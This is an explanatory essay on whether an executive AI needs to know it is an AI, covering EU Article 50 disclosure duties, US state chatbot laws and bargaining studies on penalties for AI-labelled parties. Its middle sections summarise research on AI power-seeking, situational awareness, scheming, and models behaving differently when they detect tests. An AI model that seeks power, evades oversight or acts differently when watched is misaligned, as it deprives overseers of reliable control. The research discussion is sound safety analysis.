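# Do disclosure laws and the reactions of counterparties force an executive AI to know that it is an AI?

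## What it means for an executive AI to know it is an AI

An executive AI is an AI system that does the work of a senior manager, such as planning, negotiating, contracting, hiring and reporting, whatever its formal title. Its counterparties are the suppliers, customers, job applicants, employees and regulators it deals with on the firm's behalf. In many of these dealings, the law requires someone to make sure the counterparty knows it is dealing with an AI, and people who know this may treat the system differently. It is an open question whether a system that does this work well must therefore represent the fact that it is an AI.

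Suppose a maker of office chairs puts an AI system in charge of purchasing. The system spends a week emailing a steel supplier's sales manager to negotiate the price and delivery dates for forty tonnes of tubing. The sales manager then asks, "Am I talking to a person?" The reply "No, I am an AI" could come from a system that knows it is an AI. It could also come from a rule that matches the question to a stock answer, or from a second program that checks outgoing mail. The sales manager cannot tell which of these produced the reply. They differ in how the purchasing system behaved in the week before the question and how it behaves afterwards.

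The question is whether an executive AI would be worse at its job if it did not know that it was an AI. Today's language models usually say that they are AI systems when asked, but that does not show that the job requires this knowledge.

### The argument in steps

The argument that it would is a reconstruction. Pieces of it appear in writing on AI risk and in the law of disclosure, but it does not seem to have a published statement in this form:

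1. Executive work involves counterparties.
2. The law often requires someone to tell counterparties that they face an AI, and counterparties who know it act differently.
3. Competent executive work takes both facts into account. A purchasing chief who overlooks a disclosure duty exposes the firm to penalties, and one who overlooks the supplier's reaction has planned for the wrong negotiation.
4. A system can take a fact into account in its plans only if it represents that fact.
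5. So a competent executive AI represents that it is an AI.

The claim that executive work involves counterparties is hard to deny. If the chair maker had employees do all the talking to suppliers, its system would be an adviser, not a purchasing chief. The claim about law and reactions depends on both statutes and experiments, and either could support it less than it seems to. A disclosure duty may have exceptions, and a supplier may not care who sends the order so long as the firm pays. The law also requires only that someone tell the counterparty. If that duty falls on the firm, the firm may be able to meet it with a line at the foot of every email.

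The inference from what the firm must take into account to what the AI system must know is more doubtful. Competent purchasing may well require taking AI status into account, but a firm's purchasing operation includes a planner, a mail server, compliance software and some staff, and it does not follow that the planner must be the part that does this. Even if the planner does need the fact, it may need only the information that "the agent negotiating for this firm is an AI", which falls short of the thought "I am an AI".

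A more general reason for caution is that the argument gets some of its appeal from comparison with a human manager, who could hardly do the job without knowing who and what she is. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) judged that people have often been wrong to infer that AI systems will need a capability because humans use it for the same task. He noted that one might have expected driving to require a broad understanding of what is going on, but the self-driving cars of the time had little of it.

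The "must" in the conclusion also needs care. Carlsmith gives three reasons why AI systems might end up with a capability: the task needs it or benefits from it, the most efficient available way of building the system produces it, or it is a by-product of general sophistication. The argument from disclosure relies on the first reason. Even if that argument fails, a purchasing system trained on a large part of the internet could know that it is an AI for the other two reasons.

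### Four things that "knows it is an AI" can mean

In the weakest case, the firm tells the counterparty that the system is an AI, but the system cannot see the label and does not know what it discloses. After each message leaves the purchasing system, the chair maker's mail server adds a footer stating that an AI wrote it. When the sales manager asks his question, the system might reply that it is the purchasing manager and would be glad to meet, just above a footer that contradicts it. If he noticed the footer and then took a harder line on price, the system would attribute the change to the steel market.

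A system with impersonal knowledge represents the fact that the chair maker's negotiating agent is an AI, but not the fact that it is itself that agent. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, illustrate the difference with an example from analytic philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He learns several things about Brad Pitt, but if he reads that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine, he will not look for it until it occurs to him that he might be the man in the story.

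The same gap appears in *self awareness taxonomy and eval suite proposal*, which a researcher at OpenAI wrote in July 2022 and later posted on LessWrong. It describes a hypothetical language model called OracleBot, whose training data contain a great deal about OracleBot. The model can answer detailed questions about OracleBot's design and circumstances, but it does not know that it is OracleBot.

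A purchasing system of this kind could write an accurate memo on how steel suppliers treat the chair maker's AI agent and when that agent has to disclose that it is an AI. It is less clear whether the system would then disclose this in its own emails. On the OpenAI researcher's account it would not, because nothing connects the memo to those emails. An engineer might reply that the connection is easy to add with a rule that the system should output whatever the chair maker's agent ought to write. It is debatable whether such a rule replaces first-person knowledge or is a hand-built form of it.

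First-person knowledge is a representation of the form "I am an AI" that the system uses when it chooses its own actions. The OpenAI researcher calls this ability self-location and compares it to a bridge between knowing a fact and acting on it. A model with this ability acts when it learns that the model bearing its own name should do something, but only stores the fact when it concerns another model. A purchasing system with self-location can therefore disclose that it is an AI before the sales manager asks. It does so in the opening email if the law requires it, and it chooses its first offer with his likely reaction to dealing with an AI in mind. If he suggests settling the matter over lunch at a trade fair, it proposes that a human colleague go instead, even though no rule covers that situation.

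Producing the sentence "I am an AI" is poor evidence of knowledge in this sense. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a later report by Carlsmith, raises the possibility that GPT-4 had merely memorised "I'm GPT-4, a language model trained by OpenAI" as the answer to such questions. He was reluctant to rely on this possibility, arguing that if such a claim fits coherently into a model's interactions, the default guess should be that something like real understanding lies behind it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a somewhat better test, in which the model is told to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. A model that answers in German has at least applied a fact about its own kind to its own output, though the instruction prompts it to do so. The lunch invitation would be a more telling test for an executive AI, because there the system has to notice for itself that its AI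 status matters.

The fourth condition is full situational awareness. In general terms, this is a system's knowledge of its own circumstances: that it is an AI, that a developer trained it, and whether people are now testing it or using it. Berglund and colleagues give the strictest definition, with three conditions:

- The model knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, about as well as a human machine-learning engineer does.
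- It can recognise which of these stages it is currently in.
- It holds both of these as self-locating knowledge, so that it does not stand to them as the amnesiac stands to the newspaper story.

Other definitions require less technical knowledge and place more emphasis on applying it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats situational awareness as the skill of working out which abstract knowledge is relevant to oneself and one's context, and applying it when choosing actions. The definition in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, based on 2024 work by Laine and colleagues, has three parts: knowing what one is, recognizing contexts such as testing and deployment, and being able to act sensibly on both. A purchasing system could meet this definition and still fail the one that requires an engineer's understanding of model training.

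With full situational awareness, the system might notice that the supplier quotes prices no steel mill would offer. It might conclude that its developers are checking whether it discloses, and then disclose more scrupulously than it would to a real supplier. *AI Awareness* (2025), a survey of published tests, reported that frontier models behaved similarly, accurately telling tests from real use and adjusting their responses to match. Two years earlier, Berglund and colleagues thought that models at the level of GPT-3, before any training as assistants, had at best weak situational awareness.

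Buying steel does not obviously require that. The OpenAI researcher also imagined GamerFriend, an AI that plays video games with people and chats with them during the game. It knows which agent it is and acts on what it learns about itself. When a player mentions that its makers now reward longer conversations, for example, it becomes chattier. Yet its makers removed facts about neural networks, their company and the economy from its training data, and it barely understands what a computer program is. GamerFriend is only a thought experiment, and no firm could let a purchasing chief be so ignorant of the economy. It still shows that first-person knowledge and full situational awareness are different in principle, even if they tend to occur together in practice.

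None of the four conditions implies that the system is conscious. An email footer does not, and the other three concern what information a system has and how it uses it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns against confusing situational awareness with awareness in the philosophical and psychological sense, and notes that situational awareness can be tested through behaviour. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a survey, says that a conscious model would understand and make use of its situation, but a model could make use of its situation without being conscious. As the OpenAI researcher points out, some philosophers count self-awareness as an ingredient of consciousness, but this is controversial, and having one ingredient would not be enough to make a system conscious.

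### Why it matters whether the job needs this knowledge

The question comes from a debate about whether advanced AI systems might try to take power from humans. Carlsmith's 2021 report, a standard statement of this worry, concerns systems with three properties.

A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power when done very well. His list of such tasks includes business strategy, scientific research, engineering, hacking and persuasion. A system engages in *agentic planning* if it uses models of the world to form plans that serve its objectives, and carries those plans out. A program that writes an excellent business plan on request qualifies only if it chooses its output to promote an objective of its own. A planner has *strategic awareness* if the models it plans with represent the effects of gaining and keeping power over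 people and the environment with reasonable accuracy. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use the same models to plan. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

Power helps with almost any objective, so a system that has all three properties, and whose objectives differ from what its designers intended, will by default have a reason to seek power and be able to recognize that reason. Carlsmith stresses that this is an empirical hypothesis, and he allows that training might produce planners that never consider seeking power. He wrote that it would be "a substantial source of comfort" if systems with all three properties turned out not to be uniquely useful for the tasks people want done, and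 he lists preventing planning and strategic awareness among the ways of keeping AI systems under control.

The definitions do not make it entirely clear how AI status relates to strategic awareness. Carlsmith defines strategic awareness without mentioning the self, although his sample questions (what would happen if *I* had more computing power?) are in the first person. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, is more explicit, and her summary of the argument includes the precondition that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or deployment. The OpenAI researcher likewise calls self-knowledge an important part of strategic awareness, and holds that a system needs self-location to apply that knowledge in its plans.

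A narrower hope is that firms can automate a great deal of valuable work with systems that lack the self-knowledge that power-seeking would draw on. *Scheming AIs* takes this idea seriously for coding, and more tentatively for some AI safety research, and recommends trying to avoid situational awareness where possible. Its counterexample is a personal assistant that answers emails and schedules events. Carlsmith thinks that, by default, the assistant would need a good deal of awareness of its user, the time and the situation its actions affect to do this well.

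An executive AI is much more like the assistant than the coding tool. But an assistant could know a great deal about its user's calendar without concluding anything about what it is itself. Disclosure duties and the reactions of counterparties might lead an executive AI to draw that conclusion, because they attach consequences to being an AI. If the argument from disclosure works, a large and well-paid class of jobs requires an AI to meet one of Hadshar's preconditions.

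### Three positions

One answer is that an executive AI must represent itself as an AI, so the chair maker's planner must have the thought "I am an AI" and use it. The OpenAI researcher comes close to saying this when claiming that a model that does not recognize itself as the model with its name will fail to do what it knows that model should do. But that claim is about planning in general, and extending it to disclosure and negotiation is a reconstruction.

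A rival answer is that the planner doesn't need to know it is an AI, because a separate program could add the disclosures and adjust the offers for the supplier's likely reaction. Carlsmith's sketch of a chief executive's planning divided among several programs is the natural model for this view, though it does not deal with disclosure.

One can also hold that impersonal knowledge is enough. On this view, the planner has to know that the chair maker's agent is an AI, but it can plan around that fact as it would around the price of steel, without thinking about itself. Berglund and colleagues and the OpenAI researcher give reasons to doubt this, since their amnesiac and OracleBot fail to act on such knowledge. The argument for this view is also a reconstruction, based on philosophers who deny that thoughts containing "I" play a special role in explaining action.

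Suppose the chair maker's engineers managed to remove "I am an AI" from the purchasing system, but left it with a compliance program or a file on the firm's agent. Of the three positions, only the view that self-representation is required implies that the firm would then pay more for its steel.

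## The case from disclosure law

The legal part of the argument from disclosure rests mainly on Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act. The article has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers dealings between businesses as well as sales to consumers. If the chair maker's purchasing system writes to a steel supplier in the EU, someone has to make sure the sales manager there learns he is dealing with an AI.

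The European Commission's *Article 50* page reproduces the provision, which applies to providers. A provider is the body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Providers must design and develop systems that interact directly with people so that those people are clearly informed, no later than the first interaction, that they are interacting with an AI. There are exceptions for cases where a reasonably attentive person would find this obvious, and for systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. The second exception has little relevance to an AI that buys steel.

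The European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026) explains the provision in fifty pages of guidelines. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026. According to its covering note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only once formally adopted, after all the translations were ready. They appear to have been formally adopted by 5 November 2026, when the Commission last updated its web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). The page describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages, but gives no date of adoption.

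Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is whichever is lower, so a firm with a turnover of €40 million would face at most €1.2 million. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority. Systems that were already on the market in August 2026 got no grace period for this duty.

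### When the duty applies

The European Commission sets four conditions that must all hold: the system is an AI system, it is meant to interact, the interaction is direct, and it is with natural persons. The purchasing system clearly counts as an AI system, since the definition excludes only simpler devices such as out-of-office replies and rule-based quick answers. Email negotiation also counts as interaction, because each side can write and get a relevant response. A single exchange is enough, even if the AI writes first.

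The disclosure duty applies only when people interact directly with the AI. If an employee uses an AI tool to help write to customers, the customers are not interacting directly with the AI, so the provider does not have to tell them about it. The same holds if people properly review the AI's text and send it themselves as the main correspondents, but not if a human merely could step in. The chair maker could therefore avoid disclosure by having a buyer read and send every message, but it would then be paying for a buyer as well as the system.

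The condition about natural persons can be met even when the contract is between two companies. The Commission counts professional users as natural persons and expressly includes people who represent or act for a legal entity, so the sales manager is owed the information.

The condition excludes exchanges between machines whose output is not meant to reach a person. If the steel supplier also uses an AI agent, the two agents can settle delivery dates without any notice under Article 50(1). But if a credit controller at the steel company joins the thread to approve payment terms, they must be told that they are dealing with an AI, even if a colleague already knows, because "first interaction" in the Act means the first interaction with each person.

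Whether it is obvious that a system is an AI also depends on who is dealing with it. Under a test taken from EU consumer law, the provider has to work out who is likely to encounter the system, including people outside the intended audience, and what an average member of that group would realise. The Commission gives an internal procurement assistant, used by trained staff who know that it is an AI, as one example of an obvious case. The chair maker's purchasing system might therefore fall under the exception when it talks to the company's own buyers, but not when it talks to the supplier.

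The sales manager is a professional, which counts slightly in favour of the exception. However, people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one when they meet it. The Commission would limit the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" about the nature of the interaction, and a fluent email about forty tonnes of steel tubing leaves more doubt than that. The legal commentary in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* predicts disputes over what is obvious, but a provider can avoid them by disclosing.

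### What the Commission expects of agents

Paragraph 31 of the guidelines covers AI agents that can interact with people while carrying out a task, such as managing correspondence, making purchases, or negotiating and concluding contracts. Such tasks make up a large part of an executive AI's work. Providers must design these agents to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. The Commission reasons that people should be able to tell where a message comes from, who has delegated authority to the agent, and who is accountable for what it does.

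Naming the principal is easy for the chair maker, because there is only one. A purchasing system that serves a group of companies would have to name the right subsidiary in each negotiation. To do that, it would need to know whom it represents in the deal, but not whether it is an AI.

The paragraph then addresses a problem specific to agents. A provider often cannot predict whom an agent will contact once a customer starts using it. In such cases, the Commission wants providers to build the agent to identify itself as an AI whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely, and it adds that the agent should be "instructed" to do this. For example, a message to a supplier's orders address might be read by a clerk or processed by a program. The provider cannot know which in advance if the agent finds that supplier months later, so the agent must either judge at the time whether a person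 is likely to read the message or disclose every time.

The word "instructed" somewhat supports the view that the system itself needs to know. Firms commonly instruct language models in plain words, and the most obvious instruction here is something like "You are an AI agent acting for this company; tell people so." A planner that receives and applies this instruction has been told that it is an AI. But the Commission is describing how a provider may get an agent to disclose, and it does not specify which part of the agent has to hold the information.

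Agents should also identify themselves to the people who instruct them, at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation, reporting and validation. The Commission includes steps where the agent relies on the output of other AI systems. If the chair maker's finance director approves a steel contract on the purchasing system's recommendation, the system should identify itself as an AI at that point. It is unclear how this fits with the exception for trained staff using internal assistants, who supposedly need no reminder that they are dealing with an AI. One possible reading is that the reminder matters more when someone is about to authorise an action than when they ask for a summary.

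In paragraph 40, the Commission says that one prominent notice before the first interaction is likely to suffice in most cases. It thinks periodic reminders or notices adapted to the context will probably be necessary in riskier settings, such as financial advice, legal assistance, complaints handling and situations where people need to keep control over an agent's actions. A negotiation about steel could move into one of these settings if, say, the supplier complained about damaged goods.

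Regardless of any earlier notice, providers must also ensure disclosure when someone asks the system about its nature or the origin of the interaction, and when it is reasonable to assume, from what has been said, that the person is likely to be misled or confused about either. At least one national authority has already told providers about the rule on questions. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, says that the system must clearly disclose what it is when a user asks.

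### Why some triggers depend on the conversation

Disclosure duties differ in what triggers them. A fixed trigger is one a firm can schedule in advance, such as the start of a conversation or every third hour. An on-request trigger depends on the other person asking. A context-dependent trigger depends on other features of the situation, such as whether that person seems to think they are talking to a human. The guidelines combine all three.

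When a fixed event triggers the duty to disclose, a banner is enough. The chair maker's mail server can add "This message was written by an AI agent" to the top of every email without processing what the emails are about.

When a law requires disclosure on request, something has to recognise the request. A keyword filter can easily catch "Am I talking to a person?" "Is there anyone actually there?" is harder, since the sales manager may want to know whether he is writing to an AI or may only be annoyed that nobody has answered. Still, a program that could do nothing else could recognise such questions and return a stock answer.

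The rule about confusion is more demanding. Suppose the sales manager, without asking anything, writes, "It's a relief to deal with someone who has actually worked in a factory." If the chair maker's buyer is a woman who spent ten years on a factory floor, there is nothing to correct, but if the buyer is an AI, the remark suggests that he has misunderstood whom he is dealing with. Because the words are the same in both cases, whatever detects the mistake must also use the information that the buyer is an AI.

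The system's own messages can also cause the confusion. If it writes that it will drive over on Thursday to look at a sample, the sales manager has good reason to think that it is human. A compliant system therefore has to avoid such sentences in every message or have something that catches them. It might also claim to have children or apologize for being slow because of a cold, and the provider cannot list every form that a misleading sentence might take.

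The best legal version of the argument from disclosure is reconstructed from the Commission's guidelines, but the Commission does not take this position itself. The duty to disclose covers negotiations that an executive AI conducts, and it can arise mid-conversation because the other person has a mistaken belief about the system. Recognizing the mistake requires information that the system is an AI. The planner is well placed to use this information because it reads the supplier's messages and decides how to reply. Without it, the planner would keep writing sentences that someone else had to correct.

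Most of this seems right, but the last step is doubtful, because the planner could be a convenient place for the information without having to contain it. The guidelines require that the sales manager not be left in error, but they allow any part of the system to notice the error, not only the part that negotiates with him.

### What weakens the legal case

Article 50(1) places its duty on the provider of the AI system, not on the AI, and the provider is not always the firm that uses the system. If the chair maker bought its purchasing system from a software company that sells it under the software company's name, the software company is the provider and the chair maker is the deployer, the body that uses the system under its authority. Deployers have no duty under Article 50(1), but they have other disclosure duties under Article 50, which concern emotion recognition, biometric categorisation,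 deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest.

Under Article 50(1), the penalty for a badly designed system would normally fall on the software company as the provider, which weakens the premise that a purchasing chief who overlooks a disclosure duty exposes the firm to penalties. The chair maker becomes the provider if it develops a system in-house, or modifies a purchased one (for example, with new training data), and puts it into service under its own name. The premise holds in those cases. Otherwise, a competent purchasing chief may have other reasons to care about disclosure, but it does not need to do so to protect its own firm from a fine under this provision.

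Providers can also decide which measures are adequate for making interactive systems comply, taking the guidelines into account, according to the European Commission's FAQ *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The guidelines suggest written notices, spoken announcements, icons and digital credentials that prove an agent's identity. Most of these can work without the system knowing anything about them.

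This freedom has limits. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, and neither is an invisible watermark, a vague reference to an "assistant", or a general statement that a website uses AI. Information that people can easily overlook does not count as clear. The chair maker's email footer could fail for this reason, and the Commission's example for an agent's emails puts the label at the top. But a small change to a mail server can move the line to the top without giving the purchasing system any information.

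A label at the top of every email would meet most of what the Commission asks for. It would inform each person who joins the thread, and it could name the chair maker as the principal. It would also remove the need to guess whether a human or a program reads the orders inbox, because the law does not penalise telling a program that it is dealing with an AI. If the sales manager asks his question, the label on the reply would already contain the answer.

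The text beneath the label can still contradict it. If a reply reads "Yes, I'm a person, I just type fast", the sales manager has received two incompatible statements, and it would be hard to argue that the provider had informed him clearly. The Commission also warns against human-like representations that may mislead users. So a permanent label reduces the legal problem to keeping the system's messages consistent with the fact that it is an AI. The law does not settle the technical question of whether a separate program can do this reliably.

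Another weakness is that the Act does not contain the most demanding triggers. Articles 50(1) and 50(5) together require that people learn by the first interaction that they are interacting with an AI. Neither covers someone who asks later or becomes confused, and neither requires an agent to name its principal. The Commission derives these requirements from the provision's purpose, which is to let people make informed decisions and judge how far to trust the system. A court could well accept this reading, since a notice that a person has forgotten or misunderstood does little for either aim. It could also decide that the Act requires only a clear notice at the start. In that case a banner would be enough, and the legal argument would lose the parts that depend on the conversation.

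The Commission encourages developers of general-purpose models to build identification measures into the models, which would help the companies that build products on them. If a developer trains its model to recognise and state that it is an AI, firms that use the model get that ability whether or not their business requires it. More executive AIs would then know that they are AIs, but this would not make the knowledge necessary for the job.

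### Other disclosure statutes

Laws in the United States are more fragmented, and most are about consumers. Unlike Article 50(1), they generally place the duty to disclose on the business that uses the chatbot and not only on its developer. This helps the argument, because a seller whose AI fails to disclose may itself be liable.

The law firm DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) compares the older state statutes. California's bot law, SB 1001, applies when someone uses a bot in a commercial transaction with intent to mislead another person about its artificial identity, in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and encourage the deal. The law concerns the intent of whoever uses the bot, so what the bot represents about itself is irrelevant. A firm that lets people draw their own conclusions without meaning to deceive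 them may not have to disclose anything.

Maine's law requires a business to disclose its use of a bot if that use may mislead consumers into thinking they are dealing with a human. The law does not require intent, and a plaintiff need not show that anyone was misled. New Jersey's simpler rule requires disclosure at the start whenever a bot communicates with a person about the sale or advertising of merchandise or real estate.

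Utah generally requires a firm to disclose that a consumer is dealing with an AI only if the consumer asks. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) notes that Utah narrowed its disclosure requirements in 2025. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, from the law firm Wiley, gives the details. The request must be "clear and unambiguous", so firms don't have to interpret a remark such as "Is there anyone actually there?" A firm can also avoid penalties for not answering if its AI discloses that it is an AI at the outset and throughout the interaction. In high-risk dealings with regulated professions, such as those involving financial or legal services, the disclosure must come at the start whether or not anyone asks.

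State legislatures have since turned mainly to companion chatbots. IAPP's *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (2026) reports that by June 2026 eleven states had passed laws on chatbots that interact with consumers, typically requiring disclosure to everyone and setting stricter rules for minors. The companion laws of New York, Connecticut and Washington require a notice at the start and another every three hours, though New York does not require more than one a day. These laws will seldom affect an executive AI. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* reports that many of them exempt systems with purely operational business uses, and National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) describes such an exemption for customer service in Washington. An Illinois bill would have required customer-service AI to identify itself, but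 Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it as failed.

Colorado has moved away from regulating AI systems as such. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that a new law, SB 26-189, will govern automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it. Its notices cover how a decision was made, not whether the other party in a negotiation is an AI.

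The main general rules in East Asia use fixed triggers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires businesses that offer products or services based on generative or high-impact AI to notify users in advance. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require online services to put visible labels on AI-generated content. Both are aimed at people who use an AI service. It is uncertain whether they would protect a supplier who only receives emails from another firm's agent.

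The table compares these rules. In the column on business dealings, "Possibly" means that the law, as DLA Piper describes it, protects "a person" and not only a consumer. The firm still reads all the state laws as concerned with consumers.

| Law | What makes disclosure due | Kind of trigger | Covers dealings between businesses? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1), with the guidelines | First contact with each person; a question about the system's nature; likely confusion | Fixed, on-request and context-dependent | Yes, if a human is at the other end | Applies since 2 August 2026; guidelines not binding |
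| California, SB 1001 | Intent to mislead someone about the bot's identity in a transaction | Context-dependent (the intent of the bot's user) | Possibly | In force |
| Maine | A reasonable consumer could take the bot for a human | Context-dependent | No | In force since September 2025 |
| New Jersey | A bot communicates about a sale or advertising | Fixed, at the start | Possibly | In force |
| Utah, general rule | A consumer clearly asks | On-request | No | In force; narrowed in May 2025 |
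| Utah, regulated professions | A high-risk interaction with a client | Fixed, at the start | No | In force |
| Companion laws in New York, Connecticut and Washington | The start of an interaction, then set intervals | Fixed | No | New York since November 2025, Connecticut since October 2026, Washington from January 2027 |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | An automated tool materially influences an important decision | Tied to the decision, not the conversation | No | From January 2027, unless delayed |
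| South Korea, AI Basic Act | A service uses generative or high-impact AI | Fixed, in advance | Uncertain | In force since January 2026 |
| China, labelling measures | An online service supplies AI-generated content | Fixed | Uncertain | In force since September 2025 |

The EU rule is the only one in the table that clearly covers the chair maker's negotiation with the steel supplier. The American laws matter more when an executive AI sells chairs to the public. Even where no specific statute applies, its firm could violate the Federal Trade Commission Act, the general federal law against deceptive commercial practices. DLA Piper explains that this law can require disclosure when consumers would not expect a chatbot and its presence is likely to affect what they do. This trigger also depends on context, and a clear notice to every customer would usually meet the requirement.

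### Whether federal law will displace the state rules

No federal statute had overridden these state laws by early December 2026. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported that Congress had not passed comprehensive legislation and that lawmakers and industry were debating whether such legislation should replace state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the administration's attempts to override state laws by other means. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly displace some state laws that conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the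 agency has no power to do this.

The leading bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would probably not affect chatbot disclosure laws. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would stop states from adding obligations for these developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but it would preserve state rules for businesses that deploy and use AI. It would therefore seem to leave in place a law like Maine's, which binds the business that uses the chatbot. In November 2026, one of the bill's sponsors proposed letting more protective state laws stand even in the areas it covers.

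A firm that operates under several of these laws can have its AI work out which disclosure, if any, each conversation requires. The AI would need to know the rules, where the other person is, and that the rules apply because one party to the conversation is an AI. Alternatively, the firm can disclose to everyone from the start. DLA Piper in effect recommends this when it tells advertisers to err on the side of transparency. This policy requires much less of the AI, but its cost depends on whether suppliers and customers offer worse terms once they see the label.

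## The case from how people treat AI counterparts

Suppliers may bargain differently with the chair maker's system if every email it sends is labeled as coming from an AI. If they quote AI buyers higher prices than humans, perhaps because they expect less resistance, a system that expects to be treated like a human could mistake the higher price for a sign of a steel shortage. It might then sign a year-long contract at a bad price.

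Much executive work depends on predictions like this one. A manager has to judge what other people will offer, whether they will trust her, which terms they will accept and how far they will try to take advantage of her. The factual premise of this part of the argument is that people do these things differently when they face an AI, and researchers have often tested it.

People may treat an AI counterpart differently because it is labelled an AI or because of how it behaves. The label penalty is the worse treatment a party receives because it is presented as an AI, with its behaviour held constant. AI systems may also bargain differently from humans. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 216 people and two language models from 2024 played the same trading game in separate groups, and the models made more concessions. A supplier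 who pushes such a system harder because it conceded last time is reacting to its behaviour, and would do the same to a human buyer who had conceded. To measure the label penalty, researchers have to attach different labels to the same behaviour.

### A bargaining game in which every player was human

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) isolated the effect of labelling a player as AI. They recruited people in the United States to play an online game in groups of three. Each player saw the other two marked as "Human" or "AI", but humans made every decision. The analysis covers 2,234 participants from 776 groups.

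The three players had 12 points to divide in each of ten rounds. Any two of them could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing, or all three could agree. They could not talk, so they made proposals by moving around a shared grid on which each cell stood for one division of the points. A deal became final once at least two players had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds. A point was worth £0.255 at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Each player received a bonus of up to £3.06 for one randomly chosen round. Groups and labels stayed the same throughout.

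In groups that contained both labels, players labelled as AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, while players labelled as human earned £0.879. The gap is about 18%, or 0.44 standard deviations, slightly below the conventional threshold for a medium effect.

Players who faced one opponent of each kind made lower opening offers to the "AI". Those shown as human offered 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI", while those shown as AI offered 3.23 and 2.58.

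A player's average earnings equal the share of rounds in which she is part of the final deal multiplied by what she earns in those rounds. This makes it possible to separate being left out from getting worse terms:

- *Being left out.* Players shown as AI were part of the deal in 83.5% of rounds, against 88.2% for players shown as human. This accounts for £0.044 of the gap, or 29%.
- *Worse terms.* When they were part of the deal, they earned £0.873, against £0.996. This accounts for £0.106, or 71%.

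The gap persisted even in deals that all three players accepted. Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues had earlier used the same kind of game to study gender, and found that women lost money mainly because the other players left them out. Godazgar and colleagues warn that tracking only who takes part in decisions can miss the unequal terms. If the result carries over to purchasing, the chair maker's system would still find willing suppliers, but they would charge it more.

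The gap also depended on the makeup of the group. It was £0.223 per round in groups with two "humans" and one "AI", nearly twice the £0.117 in groups with two "AIs" and one "human". This may mean the penalty is greatest while AI buyers are still rare, though a three-person game is weak evidence about markets.

The earnings gap showed no clear change over ten rounds with the same partners, although players had plenty of opportunity to notice that the "AI" bargained like a person. Players presented as human came to favor "human" opponents slightly more in their opening offers.

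The researchers also tested whether people penalize an AI less when it acts for a human. Some participants read that their group might include AI agents, and others read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. The researchers expected a smaller penalty for delegates, but the gap was £0.148 per round when participants read about delegation and £0.160 when they read only about AI agents. The data do not quite rule out a modest benefit, because a test of whether the two gaps were practically equal narrowly failed (p = 0.051). The European Commission wants agents to name the party they act for, and this result suggests that the chair maker should not count on better prices when its system does so.

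Players never learned their own label, because the screen marked their position only as "You". A woman shown to the others as an AI knew she was human and had no particular reason to think anyone believed otherwise. She was much like a purchasing system that cannot see the footer its mail server adds.

The labelled player was penalised even though she did not know her label, so the penalty depends on what the other players believe, not on what the labelled player is or knows. This strongly supports the claim that labels change how people bargain. It does not show that a player who knew her label would have done better, because the researchers told no one their own label and so had no such players for comparison.

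The game is also very different from a steel contract. Its players all came from one online panel. They could not talk to each other, which may have made the measured penalty larger. Afterwards, 9.2% of them said they had doubted whether the "AI" players were AI systems, which would tend to make the measured penalty smaller than the true one.

### Sales calls

The penalty for being labelled an AI was far larger in an older study of telephone sales. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) analysed a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not disclose what they were sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosure before the conversation cut purchases by more than 79.7%, which on these figures put the chatbot roughly level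 with the inexperienced workers.

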